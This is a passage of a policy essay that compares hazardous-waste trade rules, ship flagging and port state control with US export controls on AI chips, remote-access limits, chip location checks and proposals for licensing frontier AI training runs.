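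The Bahamas refused the cargo. After more than a year in the Caribbean, the crew began to unload it at Gonaïves in Haiti, where the Annapolis firm had described it as topsoil fertiliser. Soldiers stopped them at gunpoint, and the ship slipped away at night, leaving about 4,000 tons of ash behind. It returned to Delaware Bay, where the Coast Guard ordered it to stay at anchor. The captain ignored the order and, Müller writes, took the ship to West Africa, the Mediterranean and Southeast Asia under a series of new names. By November 1988 at least 11 countries on four continents had refused the cargo, according to a newspaper report of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The captain later admitted that the rest of the ash had gone into the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. An American court convicted two of the Annapolis firm's executives of perjury.

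Greenpeace and journalists followed the ship, so each of the 11 governments knew that others had turned it away, and renaming it did not help. Their decisions were therefore not independent. If they had been, and each country had a 20% chance of accepting the cargo, all 11 would have refused it only about 9% of the time. A developer whose AI cluster is refused by one county does not have this problem, because the chips look like any others when they reach the next.

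The ash may have been less dangerous than its reputation suggested. In 2000 a contractor removed about 2,500 tons of ash and contaminated soil from Haiti. After several American agencies had classed the material as non-hazardous, it went to a landfill in Pennsylvania in 2002. The state could therefore have taken at least that part of the cargo originally. Philadelphia had sent the ash abroad because that was cheaper and easier than persuading anyone nearby to accept it.

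### Koko

The Khian Sea's crew could not find a government that would accept its waste, but the traders who used Koko, a small port in Nigeria, did not ask for permission. An Italian businessman sent five shipments of chemical waste there between 1987 and 1988, declared as material for the building trade, according to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*. A local man stored the drums behind his bungalow for $50 a month. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping* reports that corrupt port officials helped. The scale is uncertain, because the Monitor gives a figure of 10,000 barrels and the Environment & Society Portal gives just over 2,000 drums.

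Down To Earth reports 3,500 tonnes of waste. Burying that much in the United States at $200 a ton would have cost over $700,000. Italian prices will have differed, but $50 a month was a tiny fraction of any lawful price. The only person who consented couldn't have known what he was agreeing to, and his neighbours had no say.

Nigeria made Italy take the waste back. One of the ships that carried it, the Karin B, then had trouble finding a European port. The Los Angeles Times (1989) concluded that poor countries were already becoming less available as cheap places to dump waste. Guinea-Bissau had cancelled a contract to accept 12 million tons of toxic waste, and most African governments with similar agreements abandoned them.

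### Prior informed consent, step by step

These scandals helped produce the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste that 105 states and the European Community signed in March 1989. Koko in particular spurred the negotiations, according to Olsen and Princen's *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*. The treaty's main rule, prior informed consent, allows a shipment to leave only after the receiving state has been told of it and agreed in writing. *Confronting Europe's toxics trade from below* recounts that the European Community had already extended a version of this rule to waste exported outside the Community in 1986.

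The procedure, in the text published as InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, works like this:

1. The exporting state notifies the receiving state and every transit state in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice has to explain the shipment's effects on health and the environment.
2. The receiving state replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. It also has to confirm that the exporter has a contract with a disposal firm that requires sound treatment of the waste.
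3. Transit states have 60 days to answer. The shipment needs their written consent too, unless a state has waived that requirement, in which case its silence counts as permission.
4. Only then may the exporting state let the shipment leave. A movement document travels with the waste, and each person who takes charge of it signs.
5. The disposal firm reports when it has received the waste and again when it has disposed of it.
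6. If the contract can't be completed and nobody finds another sound way to dispose of the waste, the exporting state must see that it comes back, normally within 90 days. For illegal shipments that are the exporter's fault, the limit is 30 days.

Under the treaty, the receiving state's silence counts as a refusal, so a slow or understaffed ministry does not let waste in by missing a deadline. Consent obtained by misrepresentation is invalid, a rule that would have applied to the waste described as "fertiliser" in Haiti. The exporting state also has to enforce the receiving state's decision, so a poor country does not have to catch every ship itself. But national governments decide whether to consent. People who live beside a disposal site have no vote under the treaty, and a government could agree to a shipment that a village like Koko would have refused.

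Many developing countries thought that requiring their consent was too weak a control and wanted a total ban on waste exports to them, while most rich countries preferred to move gradually, according to Blaney's *To Trade or Not to Trade*. European business groups objected that it was paternalistic to tell poorer states what they could import. The objection has some force, since the operator of a well-run recycling plant in a poor country may want the waste. But a government may also consent because it needs money or because an official has been bribed, and then its consent is weak evidence that the trade would benefit its people.

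In 1995 the treaty's members adopted a ban amendment, which did not enter into force until 5 December 2019. It forbids members of the European Union and the OECD, and Liechtenstein, to export hazardous waste to any other country for disposal or recycling, even if that country is willing to take it. The amendment binds only states that have accepted it, and the United States has never ratified even the original treaty. For the exporting states it binds, the amendment removes a large group of hosts from N in the earlier formula, whatever the value of p for each host.

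### What happened to the volume of waste

The trade kept growing, from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, according to *Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, working paper 2013, journal version 2014). To find out whether it would have grown faster without the treaty, Kellenberg and Levinson compared shipments between the same two countries before and after one of them joined, using customs records on 60 types of waste traded among 124 countries from 1988 to 2008.

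Kellenberg and Levinson found no clear evidence that the ban reduced rich countries' waste exports. After accounting for changes within each country and for the usual relationship between each pair of countries, they estimated a reduction of about 15%, which they could not distinguish from zero. A simpler comparison, allowing for distance, income and similar influences, showed that waste exports were 33% lower when the exporting country had joined the treaty, and that rich countries that had ratified the ban sent 33% less waste to poorer ones. That comparison can mislead because the countries that joined later were already trading less. Those that joined in 1992 exported an average of 1.5 million tons a year, compared with 390,000 for those that joined in 2000.

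Kellenberg and Levinson did find one clear effect, in a narrower set of 20 especially hazardous types of waste. Rich countries' shipments of these wastes to poorer countries were 44% lower when the importing country had ratified the ban. Ratification by the exporting country, which the ban relies on, made no detectable difference. So refusing the waste seems to have helped the countries that did so, although the study doesn't show where the waste went instead. Kellenberg and Levinson checked for one possible detour and found no sign that rich countries that had ratified sent their waste through rich countries that had not.

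The data are a rough guide to hazardous waste. Customs records describe what a product is, not how dangerous it is. A crushed car, for instance, counts as hazardous only if it still contains its oil and other fluids. The records were only moderately correlated (about 0.5) with what members reported under the treaty. Growth in harmless scrap could hide a real fall in hazardous trade. The study also measures tons, but a consent procedure can work without reducing tonnage if receiving states turn away bad shipments and accept good ones.

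Kellenberg and Levinson's explanation is that countries agreed to do what they would have done anyway. Others point to three ways around the rules.

Relabelling waste is probably the easiest way to avoid controls. *Electronic waste*, a 2014 paper on Indian cities, notes that exporters often call discarded electronics "second-hand goods", because the treaty allows trade in reusable goods. Shipments labelled this way would not appear among the 60 types of waste in the customs data, so the trade may have been larger than the study measured.

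Enforcement is also slow. The treaty's limit for taking back illegal waste is 30 days. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent 103 containers to Manila as recyclable plastic, and Philippine customs officers said the containers held household rubbish. Canada took back 69 of them in May 2019, after President Duterte publicly threatened Canada.

The treaty also exempts radioactive waste, and waste from a ship's normal operations if another agreement covers it. In July 2006 the Probo Koala, a Panamanian-registered ship chartered by the commodity trader Trafigura, began unloading chemical slops in Amsterdam. When the port's waste company raised its price about thirtyfold, the ship took the slops back and left. Six weeks later it unloaded more than 500 tons in Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, where a contractor dumped the waste at 12 sites around the city. Almost 100,000 people sought medical attention.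 Lawyers argued for years over whether the slops counted as waste from the ship's normal operations. In the relocation condition, T suddenly became very large when the price rose, and M was close to zero because the ship was sailing to West Africa anyway.

### China's plastic limits

China's 2018 ban on importing most plastic waste was a much larger test. China had been the world's main buyer for decades. Its imports fell from almost 6 million tonnes in 2017 to a tiny fraction of that in 2018, and exporters immediately turned to Southeast Asia. Thailand's imports more than tripled that year. Malaysia's also rose steeply, and unlicensed recyclers near Port Klang burned or dumped what they could not sell.

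These countries soon began to refuse plastic waste as well. Malaysia suspended import permits in mid-2018 and later sent containers back, Vietnam stopped issuing new licences, and Thailand imposed temporary limits before banning plastic waste imports altogether in 2025. From 2021 the Basel Convention required prior informed consent for most mixed or dirty plastic. The European Union banned exports of plastic waste to countries outside the OECD from November 2026.

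World exports of plastic waste roughly halved between 2016 and 2018, so China's neighbours can have taken only a minority of what China refused. Most of the rest stayed in the countries that had produced it, where companies recycled, buried or burned it. The leakage rate was therefore well below 100%, but the waste that did move still harmed people, including those living beside burning dumps in Malaysia.

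Waste exports can stop even if some countries would still accept them. Suppose disposal at home costs $200 a ton, and four countries would take the waste for $60, $100, $150 and $220, including freight. Once the first three refuse, the waste stays at home, because sending it to the fourth costs more than disposing of it there. Plastic waste seems to have come fairly close to this point, because it is worth so little that a modest rise in cost eliminates the profit. But countries can also lift their bans. Turkey banned most polyethylene waste in July 2021 and lifted the ban within about a week, after its recyclers complained.

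AI clusters are far from this point because they earn enough for a builder to afford a much more expensive host before giving up. To stop a cluster from being built, successive refusals would have to rule out the expensive hosts as well as the cheap ones.

### Choosing a ship's flag

A merchant ship has to be registered in a country, which its owner chooses. On the high seas, that country's law is the main one governing the ship's safety, crew and pollution. A Greek company can register a Korean-built ship in Liberia, crew it with Filipinos and never send it to a Liberian port. Sailors' unions call such a registry a "flag of convenience". International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but states have never agreed on what that means in practice.

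American shipowners began registering their ships in Panama in the 1920s, in a few cases so that passengers could drink during Prohibition, but more often to save on wages. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. Private companies in Virginia run two of the three registries.

A shipowner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork and a fee, and the ship can keep working in the meantime. In the relocation condition, both M and D are therefore almost zero, so even a small T is a reason to leave. This is jurisdiction shopping, choosing a location because its rules are easier to satisfy, though here only the ship's registration has to move. Registries also earn fees from each ship, which gives a small country a reason to keep its requirements light. Not all large registries are lax. When the Khian Sea's papers expired,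 for example, Liberia withheld its flag, and the ship registered in Honduras.

### Port state control

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-registered tanker belonging to an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. France had borne the damage but had no control over the Liberian registry. European governments responded by making more use of port state control, their existing power to inspect foreign ships in their ports. A ship has to enter Dutch waters to unload in Rotterdam, for example, and the Dutch authorities can inspect it there whatever flag it flies.

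A port that was strict on its own would mostly have lost business, because a shipowner who disliked Rotterdam's inspectors could unload in Antwerp, just as a builder can cross a county line. So in the Paris Memorandum of 1982, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to apply the same international standards, inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports, and share the results. They also agreed to treat ships from countries that had not ratified those standards no more favourably than the rest, so an owner gained nothing by registering a ship there. The memorandum now covers Canada's Atlantic ports and nearly all of Europe's coast.

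An inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and condition, and inspects it more closely if something seems wrong. If the ship is dangerous, the port detains it until the owner has repaired it. Since 2011 the members have aimed to inspect every ship that calls, the riskiest about twice a year and the safest every two or three years. They can bar a ship they have detained repeatedly. They also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often each flag's ships are detained, and a ship under a badly rated flag can expect more inspections.

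The results are encouraging. Detentions fell from about one in ten inspections in the mid-1990s to roughly one in thirty during the 2010s, although the rate has risen a little since. Ports were targeting risky ships more carefully by then, which should have pushed the rate up. The lists also changed the value of a flag to shipowners. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list because owners will pay for a registry that spares them delays. But some owners may have sent their worst ships to other regions, which would have removed those ships from the figures. Ship losses fell worldwide over the same decades, though partly because of better navigation and newer ships.

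Port inspections have also failed badly. Inspectors examined the Maltese-registered tanker Erika more than once before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, but they could not see inside its corroded tanks while it was loaded. More recently, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian and Iranian oil under obscure or false flags. They pass close to European coasts on their way to buyers in Asia, but inspectors seldom board them because they don't call at European ports.

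### The last voyage

Shipowners can avoid controls most easily when they scrap a ship. Most large ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers cut them apart on tidal mud, exposed to asbestos, oil and falling steel. These yards usually pay far more for a ship than cleaner yards would, because labour is cheap and they can sell nearly all the steel.

A worn-out ship full of asbestos is hazardous waste, so in principle the Basel Convention applies. But the ship becomes waste only when its owner decides to scrap it, and the owner can announce that decision on the high seas, where there is no exporting state to ask for consent. Since the end of 2018, the European Union has required ships flying a member state's flag to be scrapped at yards on an approved list, which includes no beaching yards, where ships are run aground and broken up. Many owners avoid this rule by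 selling the ship to a dealer, who registers it in a country such as the Comoros or Saint Kitts and Nevis for a single voyage to a beaching yard.

Owners put up with port inspections because their ships need to return, so port state control is much weaker for ships on their way to be scrapped. The Hong Kong Convention, in force since June 2025, applies partly to the scrapping yards, which owners can't do without. It requires yards to be authorised and each ship's hazardous materials to be listed, and India, Bangladesh and Pakistan have all joined. It does not forbid breaking ships up on beaches, so much of its effect depends on how strictly those governments inspect their yards.

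### What the owner could choose

Rules were easy to avoid when their control point, the thing they attached to, was something a waste trader or shipowner could choose. Traders could choose the country of disposal and the wording on the customs form, and shipowners could choose the flag. Rules attached to European ports were harder to avoid, because shipowners who wanted European customers had to use those ports.

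| Rule | Control point | What the owner could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's refusal of waste | Destination | Sail to the next country | Helped the host that refused; the waste often went elsewhere |
| Basel consent and ban | Shipment leaving the exporting state | Relabel the goods | Little measured effect on volume |
| Registry's safety rules | Flag | Register elsewhere in days | Owners chose among registries |
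| Paris Memorandum | Access to a region's ports | Give up trade with the region | Detentions fell by more than half |
| EU ship-recycling rule | Flag on the last voyage | Change flag first | Many ships still reached the beaches |

The Basel Convention only partly fits this lesson. Traders can't choose which country waste starts in, so control by the exporting state should have worked about as well as control by ports. It seems to have failed because traders could still choose how to label the cargo, and few customs officers opened the containers. Port inspections became less effective against tankers carrying Russian oil because the owners, who had once needed European ports, found enough buyers elsewhere. A control point has to be something the owner can't replace and an inspector can check, and either condition can stop being true.

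Large AI clusters do well on the second condition, since nobody can hide one or disguise it, as traders disguised waste as fertiliser. They do much worse on the first, because a host's veto applies to the site and the builder chooses the site, although moving costs far more than changing a ship's flag. AI companies have much less choice about their chips, because they depend on TSMC's output and, in many countries, on American export licences.

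## Who decides where advanced chips may go

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Another company may build them into servers in Mexico for use in Malaysia. Moving the chips can require an American licence even if they never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips that contain American designs or come from factories that use American technology.

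The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on advanced chips. It can require a licence to export a chip from the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within a country. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt it. Most leading AI companies also have their headquarters in the United States. When an American county refuses a cluster and the builder looks abroad, a single government, that of the United States, can decide whether the chips may go there.

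### Renting chips instead of buying them

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS would normally approve applications for the Gulf states and normally refuse those for China. Companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they wanted to put the chips, so they couldn't avoid the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

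Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, because BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside export law, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. Demand for chips then rose in the countries around China, and National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that capacity rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

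Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, that would equip about 160 megawatts of data-centre capacity. American officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, which it denies.

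### The limit on computing for Chinese companies

BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It has been in force since 19 November 2026. Its broadest provision requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries a combined total of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

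A chip's total processing performance is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit of 12 million. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips also exceed it. Colossus 2, the largest operating cluster, has roughly two thousand times as much computing power as the limit allows.

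A company can't get around the limit by splitting capacity between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that a network joins into one pool of computing. The link can be digital, without a dedicated cable. New York's 50-megawatt threshold has no comparable provision to stop a company from dividing a gigawatt between 21 distant sites.

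The clause will be harder to apply if the customer links the sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated suppliers and coordinate them with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. The sites would arguably form one pool, but the suppliers might not know about each other. The customer would have 14,000 H100s, about 1% of Colossus 2, which is enough for useful experiments but very little for a frontier training run.

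Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't supply the information, the law presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use. A change of tenant can also require a licence, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing that only ranks or recommends products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions.

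US export control does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Johor might try to rent computing power in Texas instead, which would add to demand for American sites.

### Where American companies may build

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. But a recipient headquartered in the United States needs no licence, as long as the supplier reports the shipments monthly. The Tech Portal notes that an earlier report also named Norway and South Africa, but the final list did not include them, so OpenAI's partners at Narvik avoided a new requirement.

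According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a July 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates but exempted government agencies and a list of approved companies. The eight American companies on the list were Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI; Anthropic was not included.

G42, which owns Stargate UAE, and the related company Core42 received a 270-day approval. The approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. After that, the companies must apply for a new one if they have not become "U.S. companies".

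For a company deciding where to put a cluster, the position in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Destination | American company | Local company |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence |
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for the eight approved companies | No licence for government agencies or, until April 2027, G42 and Core42; licence for others |
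| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| India, Norway, Japan | No licence for the destination | No licence for the destination |

The limit on serving Chinese customers applies in every row. American operators are not exempt (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

A refusal in Ohio therefore leaves Google or Microsoft almost as free to build in Malaysia as before. Expanding there may even become easier. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the Malaysian projects most exposed to a potential US curb are those that depend on Chinese demand. If some of them lose their tenants, American companies may be able to rent buildings that already have power, which would reduce D, the delay in the relocation condition. Chinese companies, by contrast, have lost much of their access to Malaysia.

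### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited

The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted American companies much more. BIS published that rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close US allies would have had easy access to chips, China and other countries under arms embargoes would have had almost none, and countries in the middle tier would have had quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for each middle-tier country as 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 high-end chips. A government could have doubled its country's quota by making certain commitments to Washington.

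Large American and allied companies could apply for an authorisation to build abroad outside these quotas if they kept no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the listed allied countries. A company with 2 gigawatts of AI chips could have installed about 500 megawatts of them in Malaysia, India and the Gulf combined. The cap was a security measure, but it would also have limited how much computing power companies could move abroad in response to an American veto, except to allied countries such as Norway and Canada. The text of the regulation is still on CustomsMobile, which republishes trade regulations.

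The chip industry strongly opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the government had written it without formal consultation and that it would weaken American leadership. SIA's members sell chips and would have lost from any quota, but several foreign governments objected too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the November text, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the old rule "has never been enforced".

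The repeal also removed a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to many countries. Without the control, an American company is freer to train a model in one country and copy it to another.

### One government, every host

Malaysia can refuse a cluster that has an American licence, so a foreign project needs both governments to agree. In the earlier example of 41 feasible hosts, each with a 5% chance of agreeing, a builder that needs no licence has an 88% chance of finding a site. Suppose another builder needs a licence and Washington has a 10% chance of granting it. If Washington judged each host separately, the builder's chance of finding a site would be 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^41, or about 19%. If Washington made one decision about the company for all hosts, the chance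 would be 0.1 × 88%, or about 9%.

In the second case, searching longer hardly helps. Even with a thousand hosts, the builder's chance could not exceed 10%. The home state's refusal covers every host at once, so it can stop the builder, which scattered counties find very difficult to do.

Washington uses this power for national security. Another National Law Review (2026) article lists what BIS considers when reviewing a licence for any of the five countries: the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement. The list does not include the neighbours' views.

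Whether a company needs a US licence for advanced chips has little to do with whether local residents want its project. ZDATA, the Chinese company whose building site in Johor covered its neighbours' cars in dust, needs a licence because of where its parent is based. A refusal by BIS may stop the project, which the residents of Iskandar Puteri could only modify. Google can equip its campus at Port Dickson without a licence, whatever the people there think of it. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. China has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but a Malaysian official who wanted a Chinese-owned cluster could fairly make it too.

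### A moratorium with an export clause

One bill in Congress would use export law to support public consent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate) on 25 March 2026. It would halt the building and upgrading of data centres nationwide until Congress passes a law on AI (Thompson and Richesin, 2026, *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*).

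That law would have to provide for government review of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the wealth from AI, and protect the climate and electricity bills. It would also have to let Americans approve or reject data centres locally. The bill would also prohibit exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports, so the bill's sponsors may find more support if they reintroduce it. President Trump could still veto it. Thompson and Richesin, analysts at S&P Global, think the bill's breadth and vagueness "suggest theatrics".

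Even so, the export clause addresses leakage more directly than anything else the United States has considered. A national moratorium without it would block clusters throughout the United States but leave Malaysia, India and the Gulf open to them. Suppose the moratorium stopped 10 gigawatts and builders put 6 of them abroad, a leakage rate of 60%. If the clause ruled out the countries that would have hosted 5 of those 6, only 1 gigawatt would move and leakage would fall to 10%. The clause would also stop clusters that foreign companies wanted for their own customers. If those came to 3 gigawatts, capacity abroad would be 2 gigawatts lower than without the law, making leakage −20%, and world capacity would be 12 gigawatts lower.

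The clause would work without a treaty because it attaches to chips that a builder can't easily replace. Other governments would also have a reason to adopt their own protections, just as ship registries improved their standards once European ports were inspecting ships under every flag.

But the conditions are so broad that few countries, if any, would meet them soon. Britain and Japan do not have the package of rules on jobs, wealth and electricity bills that the legislation describes. If officials read "similar" strictly, the clause would end nearly all American exports of AI chips, including those to hospitals and universities in allied countries. If they read it loosely, a government that already wanted a cluster could pass a consent law and ensure that consent was given. The UAE, for example, could create a local council to give it.

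The clause is also open to the objection that European businesses made to the Basel Convention's ban on waste exports, that it is paternalistic. It would go further than that ban, because it would make other countries adopt American labour and climate policies before they could buy computers. A narrower version could require only evidence that people near the site had a real chance to refuse. It would reduce model risk less than a general ban, since willing hosts could still agree, but it would be much closer to site-based consent.

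Either version would have trouble with chips that have already been exported. A clause limited to exports would not stop an American company from renting existing foreign clusters, just as the 2023 controls did not clearly stop Chinese companies from doing so. This gap would narrow within a few years as faster chips made the exported ones less valuable.

### Smuggling and chip location

Export controls also fail when people ignore them. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a November post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right, the companies may have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and renting was probably lawful at the time.

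An American AI company is much less likely to smuggle chips to escape a county's veto. It has executives, bank accounts and customers in the United States, and it can usually build abroad legally. Smuggling would become a larger problem under the moratorium bill, because buyers in many more countries would have a reason to pay for it. A few thousand chips are easy to hide in ordinary freight, but a gigawatt cluster would need hundreds of thousands, and satellite images would show the building and its cooling equipment.

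Several proposals would have the government track chips after sale. The Chip Security Act, for example, would require exported AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location. Engineers have suggested doing this by timing messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the time t until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most

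d = c × t / 2

away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. A smuggler could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem further away, but could not make it arrive sooner without copying the secret key.

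This test is good at telling Malaysia from China, but it would not tell Johor from Singapore or one American county from the next, so it would be of little use for enforcing a local vote. It also doesn't reveal who is renting the chip. SIA (2026) opposes the Chip Security Act, calling its mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The physics behind the timing method is well understood, but the security of the key and the cost of running enough servers are fair concerns.

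Officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. BIS has also warned that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give BIS a second set of figures to compare with the suppliers' reports.

### Chips from outside American reach

Huawei designs its own AI chips, and a Chinese factory can make them without a US licence. These chips are the clearest alternative for a host that the United States refuses to supply. But Huawei's largest known site is still much smaller than Colossus 2, and Chinese companies' eagerness to rent Nvidia chips abroad suggests that domestic ones don't meet their needs.

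The November rule is meant to keep it that way. Chinese designers could previously have some advanced chips made at foreign factories, which had several ways to show that a design fell outside the controls. The rule removes some of those ways and requires more designers to get approval first. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt some companies outside China too, particularly in Israel.

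American companies have little reason to use Huawei's chips, because switching would mean rewriting software and taking a serious legal risk. That could change if the moratorium bill passed and Chinese chips improved. More likely, foreign rivals would build with Chinese chips and serve the customers American companies could no longer reach. Every chip ban gives Huawei a larger market, which is the industry's best argument against using export controls for purposes other than security.

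### Disputed authority and changing policy

BIS may not have the power to regulate the renting of chips. WilmerHale notes that the agency had advised for years that its rules did not cover computing services, and had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to them. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS will find it awkward to argue that it already had this authority after asking Congress for it.

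BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered chips "for an entity" in China, including chips whose main user was a Chinese company renting from abroad, and it tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The lawyers at National Law Review are openly amused by this claim. But the export statute exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company may find it hard to challenge the claim in court.

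The licences for Malaysia and the other four countries have a stronger legal basis, because they cover physical shipments, which BIS has long controlled. If a court struck down only the limit on renting, the US government could still control where new chips go, but it would lose some control over who uses them.

A change of policy is a greater risk than a lawsuit. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it and never enforced it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS was restricting what Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia.

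Even the latest rule came out of a dispute inside the government. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). CNA reports that Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and afterwards spoke of selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

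A large foreign site can take that long to build. A company that chooses Johor today because it needs no licence there could need one before the chips arrive. A Chinese company that gives up on Johor might by then be able to buy the same chips at home.

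## Consent attached to the company, the market or a group of hosts

An export licence applies to the chips in whatever country a builder chooses, but BIS grants or refuses it on American security grounds, and nobody outside the government has a say in what the chips will train. A government could also make consent apply wherever a cluster is built by attaching it to the company that trains the model, the market where the company sells it, or the firm that operates the computers. The countries that could host a cluster could instead agree on common terms.

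### Authorisation by the home state

An AI company's home state, the country where it has its headquarters, could require permission for every large training run, wherever the run takes place. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for such a system, adapts the procedure by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computation applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator checks the safety and security measures before it agrees.
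2. While the company trains the model under monitoring, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the company plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the results satisfy the list, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the company's continuing duties.

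The regulator therefore consents first to the training and then to the release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to reach this point gradually, starting by requiring companies to notify them of large runs. He would have regulators halt runs that break the rules, and would bar companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips for a frontier run.

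The value of this consent depends partly on what happens when a regulator misses its deadline. In 1937 more than 100 people in the United States died after taking a liquid medicine that its maker had not tested for toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress then required firms to submit evidence of safety, but let them sell a drug if the regulator did not object within 60 days. Under the Basel Convention on waste, by contrast, a receiving state's silence counts as a refusal. A training regulator with too few specialists would miss many deadlines, so the rule about silence could decide more cases than the safety criteria do.

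Analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator could examine 30 models in depth, but would probably need a higher threshold or a much larger staff to do the same for 200.

### What American state laws require of companies

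No American law requires such permission yet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to the company, and all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" by who trained the model and how much computation they used. Later training also counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

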